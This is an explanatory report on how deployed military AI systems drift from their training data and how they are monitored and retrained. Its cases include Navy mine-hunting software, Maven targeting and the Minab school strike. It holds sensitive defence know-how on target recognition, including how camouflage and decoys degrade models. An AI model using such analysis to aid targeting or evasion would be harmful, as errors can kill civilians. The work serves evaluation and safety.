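# Monitoring, evaluating and retraining military AI after deployment

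## What retraining a deployed military AI system involves

Armed forces use AI systems to look for mines on the sea floor, identify vehicles in satellite images, steer drones onto their targets and summarise intelligence reports. Such a system learns to do its task, such as telling a mine from a rock, from a large set of past examples, and what it learns is reliable only as far as current conditions resemble those examples. Conditions often change, for instance when a ship moves to another sea or the enemy repaints its trucks. Retraining means changing a model with new data, away from operations, and issuing the result as a new version. It is one step in a cycle in which people use the system, monitor its performance, collect new data, retrain the model, test it and return it to service.

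### Four systems in service

The US Navy sends unmanned underwater vehicles to search for mines and other explosives. Automatic target recognition software, which finds and classifies objects of military interest in sensor data, marks suspicious shapes in the images the vehicles bring back. The Navy has worked with commercial suppliers under Project AMMO to keep the software's models current. Fiddler AI, one of the suppliers, describes this work in *U.S. Navy PMS 408 Reduces ML Model Update Time by 97%*.

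Maven is a Pentagon programme that dates from 2017. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how its vision models search satellite pictures and drone video and mark each possible target with a yellow box on screen for an analyst to check. Users can choose a weapon and order the strike on the same screen. CSIS credits the platform with helping US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran.

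Attack drones carry much smaller models. On the Ukrainian Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a pilot selects the target and an onboard computer flies the last 500 metres, using a neural network trained on hours of combat footage (NPR, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, 2026). This design is attractive because jamming the radio link no longer stops the drone.

Large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary language, now also run on classified networks. In March 2026, a source familiar with the work told CBS News that Claude, the model then in use, mainly sifted and summarised intelligence reports (*How the military is using AI in war*). In May the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies to put AI on classified networks, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*.

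### How a model learns

A target recogniser is a formula, y = f<sub>θ</sub>(x), where x is an image, y is the answer (target or not), and θ stands for the weights, the adjustable numbers that determine the answer. *Improved Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery* (Moore, Hurt and Malof, 2026) compared sonar models ranging from under a million to 303 million weights.

Training starts with images whose ground truth people have already established: this one shows a target, that one a rock. The model gives its answer for an image, and a formula called the loss, written L, measures how wrong the answer was. The training program then works out, for every weight, which direction of change would reduce the loss, and moves each weight a little that way:

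θ ← θ − λ ∇<sub>θ</sub> L(f<sub>θ</sub>(x), y)

The symbol ∇<sub>θ</sub> stands for the slope of the loss with respect to the weights, and λ sets the size of the step. In practice the program averages over a batch of images before each step. Moore and colleagues ran through their whole training set forty times.

A model's score on its own training images is a poor guide to how well it will do on new ones, because the model may have learned quirks of the training images. Developers therefore hold back some labelled data and count the model's mistakes on it. Suppose a drone returns with 16,000 images, 100 of which show a mine. The ratio of one target to 159 other objects comes from one of the sets that Moore and colleagues used for checking; the other numbers are made up for illustration.

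| | Model reports a target | Model reports nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real target | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not a target | 159 | 15,741 | 15,900 |

Recall is the share of real targets that the model finds, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of its detections that are real, here 90 out of 249, or 36%. The false alarm rate is the share of non-targets that the model wrongly reports, here 159 out of 15,900, or 1%. Even with this low rate, nearly two out of three alarms are false, because the sea floor holds so much more clutter than mines.

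The three numbers also trade off against each other. The model gives each image a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as a detection. A lower threshold finds more of the mines but raises more false alarms, so a single figure is hard to interpret. Ukraine's defence ministry said in 2025 that Avengers, its system for analysing drone video, could identify about 70% of enemy equipment, a figure repeated in UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?*. That figure is roughly the system's recall, and it doesn't measure how many of the detections were wrong.

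### Why a fielded model stands still and ages anyway

When the developers are satisfied with the model, they stop updating its weights and deploy it. It goes on classifying images in service, but its weights no longer change.

The main reason is that a test result describes only the weights that were tested, so it no longer applies if they change in service. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023) lists behaviour that keeps developing after deployment among the things that make learned systems hard to test. Civil aviation seems to be heading the same way. According to *Future Trends in UAS Technology*, from the drone-industry blog 120mAGL, the European regulator's 2025 proposal for trustworthy AI does not cover systems that learn in use. Learning in the field is also difficult in practice, because the update rule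 above requires y, the true answer, which is seldom available to a drone.

A frozen model will do the same arithmetic on the same image in five years' time, but over time the images it receives match less closely with its training distribution, the mix of situations in the data it learned from. Engineers call this drift. Either the images come to look different, or the right answer for the same image changes, as when an army starts moving its launchers in ordinary civilian trucks.

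The sonar experiment shows roughly how much the setting matters. Moore and colleagues had images from three sea areas with different conditions. They trained each model on two areas and tested it on the third, rotating which area was left out. Every model became nearly perfect on its training images. In the unfamiliar area, average precision, which summarizes a model's precision as its threshold falls and its recall rises, ranged from 55 out of 100 for the weakest model to 90 for the best. The choice of model clearly matters a lot, but the developers could tell almost nothing from the training results about which model would do well in a new area.

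Precision also depends on the number of targets. If the drone in the table moves to an area with half as many mines, with its recall and false alarm rate unchanged, its precision falls from 36% to about 22%. The system looks worse to the analyst, although the model is no worse at telling a mine from a rock.

### Four ways to change it

Retraining uses the same mechanism as initial training, but its purpose is to repair the effects of drift and its data are newer or additional examples (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026, *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*). Developers can retrain on the old and new data together, which takes more computation, or on recent data alone, which risks making the model worse at handling older cases. A scheduled date, a drop in performance or a person's decision can trigger retraining.

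Fine-tuning adjusts an existing model with a smaller set of data. It suits military work because pictures of real targets are scarce. *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers*, a 2026 sonar paper, takes a general vision model trained on ordinary photographs and adapts it to sonar by training a small number of additional weights. In Moore and colleagues' experiments, starting from weights trained on photographs instead of random weights raised one network's average precision from 52 to 76.

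In online learning, the model changes its own weights while in use. The international standard ISO/IEC 22989, as quoted in the Estonian terminology entry AKIT's *continuous learning (1)*, describes incremental training during the operation phase. The important difference from retraining is that online learning has no release step at which a tester can examine a finished version and reject it, unless someone builds one in.

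The last option is to replace the model. This is usual with commercial large language models because the companies that develop them control the weights, though some suppliers tune versions for government use. The Pentagon began a large replacement in 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic, the maker of Claude, over the uses its contract would allow. In September a senior official said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A replacement may well be better on average, but it shares no weights with its predecessor, so users have little reason to expect it to fail in the same situations.

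### Once around the cycle

After the operator launches the mine-hunting drone, an analyst reviews the shapes its software has marked. Meanwhile, monitoring software compares the incoming images with a reference set, often the training data. *Update Opacity* (2026) describes the usual arrangement: the monitoring software computes indicators of how far the two sets have diverged, and when an indicator passes a threshold, people investigate, retrain the model or return to an earlier version (a rollback). *Arize Ai*, a catalogue page from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, describes one such tool. It groups similar images for the Navy project so that the model's developers notice new kinds of target sooner.

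Then the data has to come off the vehicle, which must be planned for years ahead. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies study for the US Air Force, stressed that a platform must be able to record its sensor data and the model's outputs, and send both back in a form developers can use. If the requirements for the aircraft or drone don't include this, developers will have no data from it to retrain on. People then label the new material. In Maven, some of this work falls to the analysts who use the system, and the agency responsible for its vision models wants more of their feedback to reach the models, according to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*.

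The developer, usually a contractor, retrains the model and converts it to run on the small computer aboard the vehicle. The developer tests the model first, and then government testers should test it on an independent dataset that the developer has never seen. In the US Air Force, developmental testers check whether a system meets its technical specification, and operational testers check whether ordinary crews can carry out a mission with it in conditions close to combat. A system that fails returns to the previous stage. The programme office, the military team that manages the system, writes the test plan and handles the new version's release to the operator.

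The National Academies committee judged in 2023 that the two-stage process had worked well for most Air Force weapon systems for 70 years but failed for AI and software because it was not designed for them. It is also not always clear what should start the retraining cycle. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) found no standard criteria in US policy for when declining performance requires a programme office to act.

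### What sets the military case apart

Many companies run this cycle every week. The National Academies committee noted that some makers of self-driving cars have their vehicles save the moments when the human driver and the software disagree. Each of these moments provides a hint about the right answer that takes little effort to gather, and the whole fleet collects them.

Mines are rare, so a navy retraining mine-detection software has few real examples to use. When the software marks a shape on the sea floor, the navy may not learn whether it is a mine until a diver or a second vehicle inspects it, and it may never learn. If the software misses a mine, nobody inspects it, so the most serious errors are also the least likely to reach the training data.

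Military opponents change their behavior to defeat an AI system, whereas road traffic doesn't change in order to defeat a self-driving car. The supplier Latent AI quotes Alex Campbell, who leads DIU's work with the Navy, as saying that the software has to cope with both a different ocean and adversaries who keep changing their tactics. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, expects AI without regular updates to "go stale" in a conflict and become worse than having no AI. His view is based on experience rather than measurement, but the reasoning seems sound, because an enemy who finds a disguise that works will use it again.

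Commercial retraining tools also tend to require a fast, permanent connection to a data centre. Forward units often lack one, especially in a crisis, and the National Academies committee thought that some would have to retrain and test models on site, with staff who have the skills to do it. Secrecy also restricts retraining. Maven's main platform runs on classified networks, which severely limits the choice of language models, according to CSIS, and only people with the right clearance can see footage from a secret sensor.

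Mistakes can also kill people, since a wrong label in Maven can inform a decision to strike. In *Without GPS and constant communication*, by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, an expert gave a similar reason for keeping an operator involved: a drone that flies 200 kilometres by itself may develop an error on the way and threaten civilians or its own side.

Military AI has to be updated quickly because enemies adapt, but testing each update takes time, and an error could kill people. Shanahan wants the services to get used to updates within hours or days instead of months or years, but he also warns that competition with China could cut testing short. He tentatively suggests training people in combat units to test updates themselves, since there may be no time during a war to send every new version back to a central test facility.

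## How battlefield conditions drift away from the training data

A training distribution has two parts: the images a model learned from and the right answer for each. Statisticians describe them together as a joint probability, p(x, y), the chance that the sensor delivers image x and that the right answer is y. It splits in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x) = p(x | y) p(y)

Here p(x) is how often each kind of image appears, and p(y) is how often each answer is the correct one, such as the share of sonar contacts that are mines. The bar means "given", so p(y | x) is the chance that a contact is a mine given what it looks like, and p(x | y) describes what mines or rocks look like. Engineers sort drift by which of these terms changes, because each kind needs a different repair.

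### Three kinds of drift

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the probability of each label given the input, p(y | x), stays the same. This can happen when a mine-hunting drone moves from smooth sand to rock and weed, when snow covers the ground, or when the navy fits a new sonar. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night.

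It may seem odd that this does any harm, since the right answers are the same as before. The trouble is that no model is equally good on every kind of image. Write e(x) for a model's error rate on images of kind x. Its average error is then

Σ p(x) e(x)

A frozen model's error rate e(x) on each kind of image is fixed, so its average error depends on the mix of images. Suppose a model errs on 2% of sandy images and 40% of rocky ones. If the training images are 95% sandy and 5% rocky, its average error on them is about 4%. On a coast where 70% of the images are rocky and 30% sandy, its average error is about 29%. Training tends to produce this unevenness because it reduces the average loss, which the few rocky images barely affect. For conditions missing from the training data, such as snow in a collection of desert pictures, e(x) is unknown until someone measures it.

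In label shift, p(y) changes and p(x | y) stays the same. For example, mines become rarer, but mines and rocks each look as they did before. Precision falls while recall and the false alarm rate stay the same, as in the earlier case of an area with half as many mines. The model's scores also become too high. A contact with a 50% chance of being a mine where one contact in ten is a mine has only about an 8% chance where one in a hundred is. Users can often correct for this without retraining, by rescaling the scores or raising the threshold, if they know roughly how common mines now are. Hodge and colleagues also count the arrival of a new class as label shift. A type of mine that was absent from the training data is a harder problem, and changing the threshold doesn't solve it.

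Concept shift is a change in p(y | x) while p(x) stays the same. For example, an army may start moving launchers in ordinary civilian trucks, so a truck that looks civilian may now carry a launcher. New rules of engagement can have the same effect. If a model learned to mark "targets" and the new rules put some class of vehicle off limits, many of its correct answers become wrong even though the images haven't changed. This is a good reason to train models to name objects and to leave decisions about what a force may strike to a separate step.

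Concept shift also makes some of the old labels wrong, and a developer who keeps them trains the model on conflicting labels for the same kind of picture. After covariate shift, by contrast, the old examples are still correct and developers can simply add new ones. Retraining on pictures can't teach a model to pick out the launcher trucks if they look exactly like the others. Even a perfect model can then only report that perhaps one such truck in fifty is a launcher, and the operator needs another source of information to tell which.

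### A mine detector in a new sea

Real changes of scene usually mix the kinds. A drone that moves to another sea meets both a different seabed and a different number of mines. If r is recall, f the false alarm rate and q the share of contacts that are mines, then

precision = r q / (r q + f (1 − q))

In this hypothetical example, a detector with a recall of 0.90 and a false alarm rate of 0.05 processes 10,000 contacts in each of three settings.

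| Setting | Mines present | Mines found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of contacts are mines | 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1% of contacts are mines | 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 1% are mines, and a new seabed raises the false alarm rate to 0.15 | 100 | 90 | 1,485 | 5.7% |

Label shift alone lowers precision from 67% in the first row to 15% in the second. The third row adds covariate shift, since the new seabed has more of the rocks that the model mistakes for mines. If a diver has to inspect every alarm, the two shifts together raise the number of dives per mine found from 1.5 to 17 or 18. A new seabed would probably lower recall as well, so the example likely understates how much the detector's performance would fall.

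The total number of alarms rises by only about a sixth, from 1,350 in the first setting to 1,575 in the third, while the chance that any one alarm is real falls more than tenfold. The drop in real alarms nearly offsets the rise in false ones, so the total gives little warning of the problem. This is one reason why statistical drift detection has to measure more than how often the software raises an alarm.

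### Terrain, weather and worn sensors

Much drift has nothing to do with an enemy. The US Navy's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, a 2023 call for proposals, describes a case in mine hunting. The Navy's developers had built its recognition software for uniform seabeds with little marine life, and the software had trouble telling targets from clutter in coastal waters with a varied bottom and plenty of fish. The call gives no error rates, but its main aim is to reduce false alarms. When a bidder asked whether the sensors would change, the Navy replied that they probably would, and that it did not expect an algorithm to work on kinds of data it had not been trained on. That position is realistic, and it means that every new sensor requires retraining.

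Some drift is gradual. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a study for the US Air Force, lists changing landscapes in satellite pictures and dirt building up on sensors. It also lists updates to a sensor's own software, which are easy to overlook because the crew installing them is maintaining a camera and may not think of the model that reads its pictures. Hodge and colleagues mention worn mountings that let a sensor vibrate, and a program that supplies a temperature in Fahrenheit to another that expects Celsius.

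Armed forces also move models between platforms on purpose. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist who published a book on the Maven programme in 2026, described one such attempt in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, a Carnegie Endowment podcast (Bateman and Manson, 2026). Developers took Maven algorithms that searched satellite images for objects such as tanks and adapted them to run on drones and look for Chinese ships. They trained the algorithms on a huge amount of imagery from the region, and the algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson judged that target recognition on these drones had not succeeded. Drift was only part of the problem, since she also blamed late deliveries, infighting and the difficulty of fitting software to many different drones. She told The Wire China that some of the vessels that supplied the video had a single camera, and a drop of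 sea spray on the lens could interrupt the tracking.

Battle damage also changes how targets look, even when nobody is trying to disguise them. Manson said in the same interview that Maven's algorithms could not recognize tanks in Ukraine that had lost their turrets, so they were no use for judging whether a strike had worked. The training data had shown intact tanks.

### Changes the enemy makes

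An opponent can produce each kind of drift deliberately, and without breaking into any computer. The National Academies chapter makes this point about camouflage, concealment and deception: an enemy who alters the scene attacks the model through its sensors. (Tampering with the training data itself is a separate attack.)

An enemy can use camouflage to make real targets look like the images on which a model does badly. Suppose a model finds every vehicle in the open and misses every vehicle under netting. If one in ten vehicles in the test set is under netting, the model's recall in testing is 90%. If the enemy then covers half of its vehicles, recall falls to 50%, and if it covers them all, to zero. Snow might hide some vehicles too, but the enemy can choose to cover the ones it most wants to keep. A test average is therefore a much less reliable guide to performance against an opponent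 than to performance in changing weather.

Decoys make an object's shape a less reliable sign of what it is. If nearly everything shaped like a tank used to be a tank, and the enemy sets out one inflatable tank for each real one, the chance that a tank-shaped object is real drops to about half. This is concept shift, and it affects a model that recognises shapes perfectly as much as a poor one, unless the sensor picks up something that distinguishes rubber from steel. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* describes a US Army exercise at Fort Liberty in which an algorithm searching commercial satellite imagery identified an inflatable tank as a tank, and a Marine missile system then struck it. The organisers had put the inflatable there as the target, so the algorithm did what they wanted, but an enemy could put one there as well.

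Jamming adds noise or gaps to sensor data. According to the National Academies chapter, noise too faint for a person to notice may cause a model to make errors. One response is to change sensors. Maven's developers began training models on satellite photographs in 2020, and Kraus (2026) notes in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* that satellites are harder to jam or shoot down than drones. This change introduces a new covariate shift, since a truck seen from orbit looks little like a truck seen from a drone. New equipment adds a class that was not in the training data, and the model will often assign the object to the closest known class.

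Drift caused by the enemy differs from natural drift mainly in what happens after the model is retrained. A model that has learned to cope with snow can go on doing so, but one that has learned to detect a type of camouflage netting gives the enemy a reason to switch to another. However, an enemy rarely sees a model's output and has to guess its weaknesses from which vehicles are hit and which are spared, which is slow and unreliable. Disguising vehicles also takes time and makes them less mobile. Enemy drift may therefore arrive more slowly than the worst case suggests, particularly where several kinds of sensor cover the same ground.

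### How far Maven's accuracy fell

The best-known figures for drift in service come from Maven. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* summarises the baseline that Bloomberg reported in 2024. In tests, the system identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts with the 18th Airborne Corps. The training data was weighted heavily towards deserts, and the system's success rate was lower elsewhere.

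Manson told The Wire China that models that had become good enough in the desert dropped to 30% accuracy or less in the Philippines, because the background was green and the objects were different. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of her book, gives the earlier figure as 70% in Afghanistan. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the models failed on snow and tanks, and detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%.

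Maven was weakest in the opening weeks of the war, when Kyiv was under threat. The Americans pointed more satellites at Ukraine, gathered images of the long Russian column on the road to Kyiv and had their suppliers retrain the models, sometimes overnight. The models' scores began to rise. By May, Kraus writes, the 18th Airborne Corps was regularly using Maven to help pass possible targets to the Ukrainians, and on its busiest day it passed on 267.

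These figures come from a reporter's interviews with people who built and used the system, not from a controlled study. In both the Philippines and Ukraine, the background and the objects changed together, so their effects can't be separated, and "accuracy" may not mean the same thing each time. The recovery after training on local images still suggests drift, because a model that was simply bad would not have improved much. Part of the gain may also come from selection. *Point, click, destroy* reports that in 2021 and 2022 the programme cut more than 1,500 algorithms down to about two dozen for use in Ukraine, and keeping only the best of a large number raises the average even if no single algorithm improves.

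Early accuracy figures for Maven seem to conflict. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats an early claim that the algorithm identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80% accuracy a week after its combat trials began. Kraus, drawing on Manson's book, writes that more than half of the detections in the same period were wrong. Both could be true if the 80% was something like recall, the share of real objects that the algorithm detected. Long after Maven was first used in Ukraine, it was producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre, according to *Point, click, destroy*. At that rate, analysts would have to dismiss a thousand incorrect detections on a satellite image covering 100 square kilometres.

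*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes another case besides Maven, an algorithm whose real success rate was more like 25%. The underlying difficulty, according to the article, is that an air force can't photograph Chinese or Russian missile launchers from every angle and in all weather, as a company building self-driving cars can with pedestrians. When the training data covers fewer angles, a smaller change in the images is enough to take them outside that data.

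The Modern War Institute's *MWI Autonomy Papers 2* (2026) concludes that these algorithms are reliable only where operations match the training environment. The Maven figures fit this conclusion, but the sonar experiment by Moore and colleagues fits it less well because their best model still did well in sea areas it had not trained on.

### When the target records are old

People easily confuse a stale model with a stale target database. A model is stale when its weights no longer suit the images it receives, while a database is stale when its entry for a place no longer describes that place. Retraining fixes the model, but someone has to look at the site again to correct the database.

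On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The building had once been part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard naval base. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites preliminary findings, obtained by the New York Times, that officers at US Central Command had drawn up the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data.

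CNN's sources later said that much of the intelligence behind the war's opening targets, including the data on the base beside the school, was more than ten years old (Aydogan (2026), *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*). Analysts had been updating records before the war, but they began with mobile and more threatening sites, so fixed sites waited. Satellite pictures from 2013 show the school and the base as one compound, but by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance (Straight Arrow News, *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*). An American analyst noted changes at the site in 2019 but, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, entered the note in a system that wasn't connected to the main database planners used to develop targets.

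So the error was in a database record, and there is no evidence that a recognition model misidentified the school. The case resembles concept shift in one respect, because the coordinates stayed the same while the correct answer for them changed. But the mistake was not in a model's learned weights, so retraining a vision model would not have corrected the database entry.

Officials also told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on the Maven Smart System and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, as Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports. Maven had helped cut staff work on target lists from hours to minutes (Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*). Palantir, which makes the system, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that nothing showed its software to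 be at fault. Both accounts can be true. On the available evidence, the software did not fail at any task it had been given, but some users expected it to do a check that nobody had assigned to it. All of this rests on anonymous officials. In October the Pentagon still had not released its report and planned to withhold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

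Palantir has since added a tool to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. Several targeting experts have suggested an automatic comparison with public sources such as Google Maps, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV in June. Either check might have identified a school that had operated openly for years. But the Pentagon's target-development platform already had alerts for records that needed rechecking, and commanders in a hurry set them aside, according to CNN's sources.

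## Detecting drift when the right answers are unknown

A navy seldom finds out which mines its software has missed, so it usually can't calculate the software's recall. Precision is easier to measure because divers can inspect the objects the software flagged, but their findings may come weeks after the images. If an attack drone destroys itself far from any camera, its operators may never learn whether it identified the target correctly. Uncooperative radar targets are also hard to verify in real time, so labelling an echo takes manual checks, other sources or later analysis, as Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*.

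Most monitoring therefore relies on indirect evidence, such as the images coming in and the scores the model gives them.

### Comparing new inputs with old ones

A common measure is the population stability index, which lenders use to monitor credit-scoring models. The software sorts a reference set and the new data into the same bins. If e<sub>i</sub> is the share of the reference set in bin i and a<sub>i</sub> the share of the new data, then

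PSI = Σ (a<sub>i</sub> − e<sub>i</sub>) ln(a<sub>i</sub> / e<sub>i</sub>)

Suppose a navy bins its sonar images by how rough the seabed looks.

| Seabed | Training images | New images | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 50% | 30% | 0.10 |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Rough | 20% | 40% | 0.14 |

The total is about 0.24, above the customary alarm level of 0.2.

The formula does not take the model into account, so it produces the same alarm whether or not the model's error rate has risen. A model that errs on 3% of images on every kind of seabed is as good as before, while one that errs on 2% of smooth, 10% of mixed and 40% of rough images goes from 12% errors to about 20%. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) note in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that engineers use input drift as a stand-in for falling performance even though the two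 correlate only weakly.

The same alarm can also need different repairs, depending on its cause. Leest and colleagues use the example of a music service whose records show customers becoming less active. If customers really are losing interest, the model may need retraining. If a database fault has replaced their activity with zeros, engineers should fix the database, because retraining would only fit the model to the fault. Similarly, data from a failing sonar could look like data from a new seabed.

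An index computed on the model's inputs may not detect concept shift. When launchers start to travel in ordinary trucks, the pictures fall into the same bins as before and the index stays near zero. Monitoring the model's outputs doesn't necessarily help. In the earlier example of a mine detector in a new sea, the number of alarms hardly changed while precision fell sharply, and the index for the outputs would be only 0.004.

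The index can also raise false alarms. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on a standard set of income data in which nothing had changed. With 50 records a day, the index raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 100 records it did so on 29 days, with 150 on about 12, and with 200 on fewer than two. Random variation explains much of this. If the reference set is large, it alone gives an average index of about (B − 1)/n for B bins and n new records. Singh used ten bins, so the average for 50 records is about 0.18, just under the alarm level.

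The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did better. It measures the largest gap between the two sets' cumulative distributions, which show the share of values below each point. It raised an alarm on fewer than one in 30 drift-free days and detected drift on up to 90% of the days that had it. A more elaborate method, maximum mean discrepancy, detected almost nothing at its default settings. Singh shifted only one column, people's ages, so this ranking may not hold for images, where thousands of pixels change together.

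Some detectors monitor the model's error rate instead, which requires labels. Even these are hard to tune. *What Changed?* (2026) set several of them to give no false alarms on unchanging data. One then missed every change in a standard test stream, and another missed 60% of them. Every detector that could meet the no-false-alarm condition still raised an alarm when only the inputs had changed, which wrongly implied a need to retrain. Such results are hard to compare across studies because, according to *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026), existing benchmarks have no consistent rule for which alarms count as detecting a given change.

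### Flagging unfamiliar images

Out-of-distribution detection tries to tell whether an individual image resembles the training data. Many versions use the model's features, the numbers it computes just before its final answer. A simple version measures the distance from a new image's features to those of the nearest training image and flags the new image if that distance is above a threshold. Developers set the threshold so that only about 1% of familiar images are flagged.

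In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) tested this method on radar images of targets. The researchers, most of them from US Navy and Air Force laboratories, trained models on simulated images with heavy noise added. They then compared the method's flags with the accuracy of four of the models on other images.

| Test images | Flagged as unfamiliar | Classified correctly |
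|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise as in training | 1–2% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real, from a similar angle | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, from a steeper angle | 82–96% | 26–81% |

The method flagged far more of the noise-free simulated images than of the real images from a similar angle, although the models did much better on the simulated ones. At the steeper angle, the model with the most flags was also the most accurate, though that set held only 114 images of two target types. Still, among real images from the similar angle, the models got 76–92% of the unflagged ones right and only 52–78% of the flagged ones. A flag is therefore a fair reason to have a person look at an image, but the share of flagged images is a poor estimate of the model's accuracy.

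Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that these methods have a basic flaw. A classifier only has to learn what separates its known classes, and a new object may differ from them in other ways. They trained a network on aircraft, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A standard distance method had an AUROC of 0.537 at telling the dogs from the known classes. AUROC is the chance that the method rates a random unknown object as less familiar than a random known one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Similarly, a model that separates tanks from trucks by their tracks may not learn what distinguishes a tracked howitzer from a tank.

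Newer work suggests that part of this can be fixed. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, studied detectors that draw a box around each object, including one that labelled a giraffe as a horse with a confidence of 0.96. Their method takes its features from a layer before the part of the network built only for the known classes. It also compares each box with known objects in boxes of similar size, because small objects and those cut off by the edge of the picture tend to get different scores even when they are known. Its AUROC was between 0.915 and 0.975 on everyday photographs and driving scenes.

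As with mines, even a good method raises mostly false flags when unknown objects are rare. If 1% of detected objects are of an unknown type, and a method flags 80% of those and 5% of the rest, only about 14% of its flags are correct. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) points out that the usual scores leave out objects that the detector never puts a box around. This may be the worse problem for a military user, because the method can't flag a new launcher that the detector misses.

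### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

A classifier usually gives each answer a confidence between 0 and 1. The model is well calibrated if these numbers match how often it is right, so that about 90% of the answers with a confidence of 0.9 are correct. Its average confidence then equals its accuracy, so evaluators can estimate accuracy without labels. Developers can check calibration before deployment, but drift can make the model poorly calibrated afterwards.

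The best-known military example is an experimental US Air Force target recogniser, which Major General Daniel Simpson described in 2021. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first did well on data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from a different sensor, looking for several missiles from almost directly above, and was correct about 25% of the time while its confidence was about 90%. Anyone monitoring it by average confidence would have overestimated its accuracy by about 65 percentage points.

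Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm, and worried more about the misplaced confidence than the low accuracy. The 25% figure came from a test of an experimental program, though Military Times has since described it as accuracy in real conditions. The article gives no sample size and doesn't define "accurate", so the case shows how large the gap can get but not how common such gaps are.

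A model can be highly confident about strange data because the usual formula turns its scores for the known classes into shares that add up to one. If a picture looks a little like a missile and even less like anything else on the list, "missile" can still get a share close to one.

Zang and colleagues measured the problem using recordings from a coastal radar in China, made over about three days in 2022 as the sea state varied. The targets were ships and buoys, plus one simulated target. They trained each detector on one recording of about a minute and tested it on the 70 others. Error rates estimated from average confidence were off by a mean of 32 percentage points, with mild and severe failures weighted equally. The estimates were mostly too optimistic, and they were least accurate where the detector had degraded most.

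The best of their own methods missed by only about 2 points. It compares the detector's outputs with the mix of targets and clutter in the training data, and calculates how much probability would have to move from one class to the other to make them match. This works only if the share of targets stays roughly the same. If a perfect detector moved from waters where 10% of contacts are targets to waters where 1% are, the basic version of the method would report a 9% error rate, because 9% of the probability would have to move to match the training mix. The approach looks promising for a fixed radar in changing weather, but much less so for mine hunting, where the share of mines varies from place to place.

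Rare classes cause further trouble. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, working with medical and ordinary images, found that models tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. Correcting each class separately and combining several confidence measures cut the estimation error by 43% in their realistic classification tasks. Calibrated probabilities also allow an estimate of recall:

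estimated recall = (sum of target probabilities over reported contacts) / (sum over all contacts)

For mines, this estimate depends on very small probabilities. In the first table of the report, the model raised 249 alarms, 90 of them real, and missed 10 mines among the other 15,751 images. A calibrated model would give those other images an average mine probability of about 0.0006, and the formula would return a recall of 90%. If the true average were 0.0013, the model would have missed about 20 mines and recall would be 82%. Confirming such a small difference requires labelled images from the new area, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

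### Checking a random sample by hand

The direct method is to draw contacts at random, have people establish what each one is, and count the model's mistakes. It needs no assumption about the kind of drift, but when targets are rare, people have to check many contacts.

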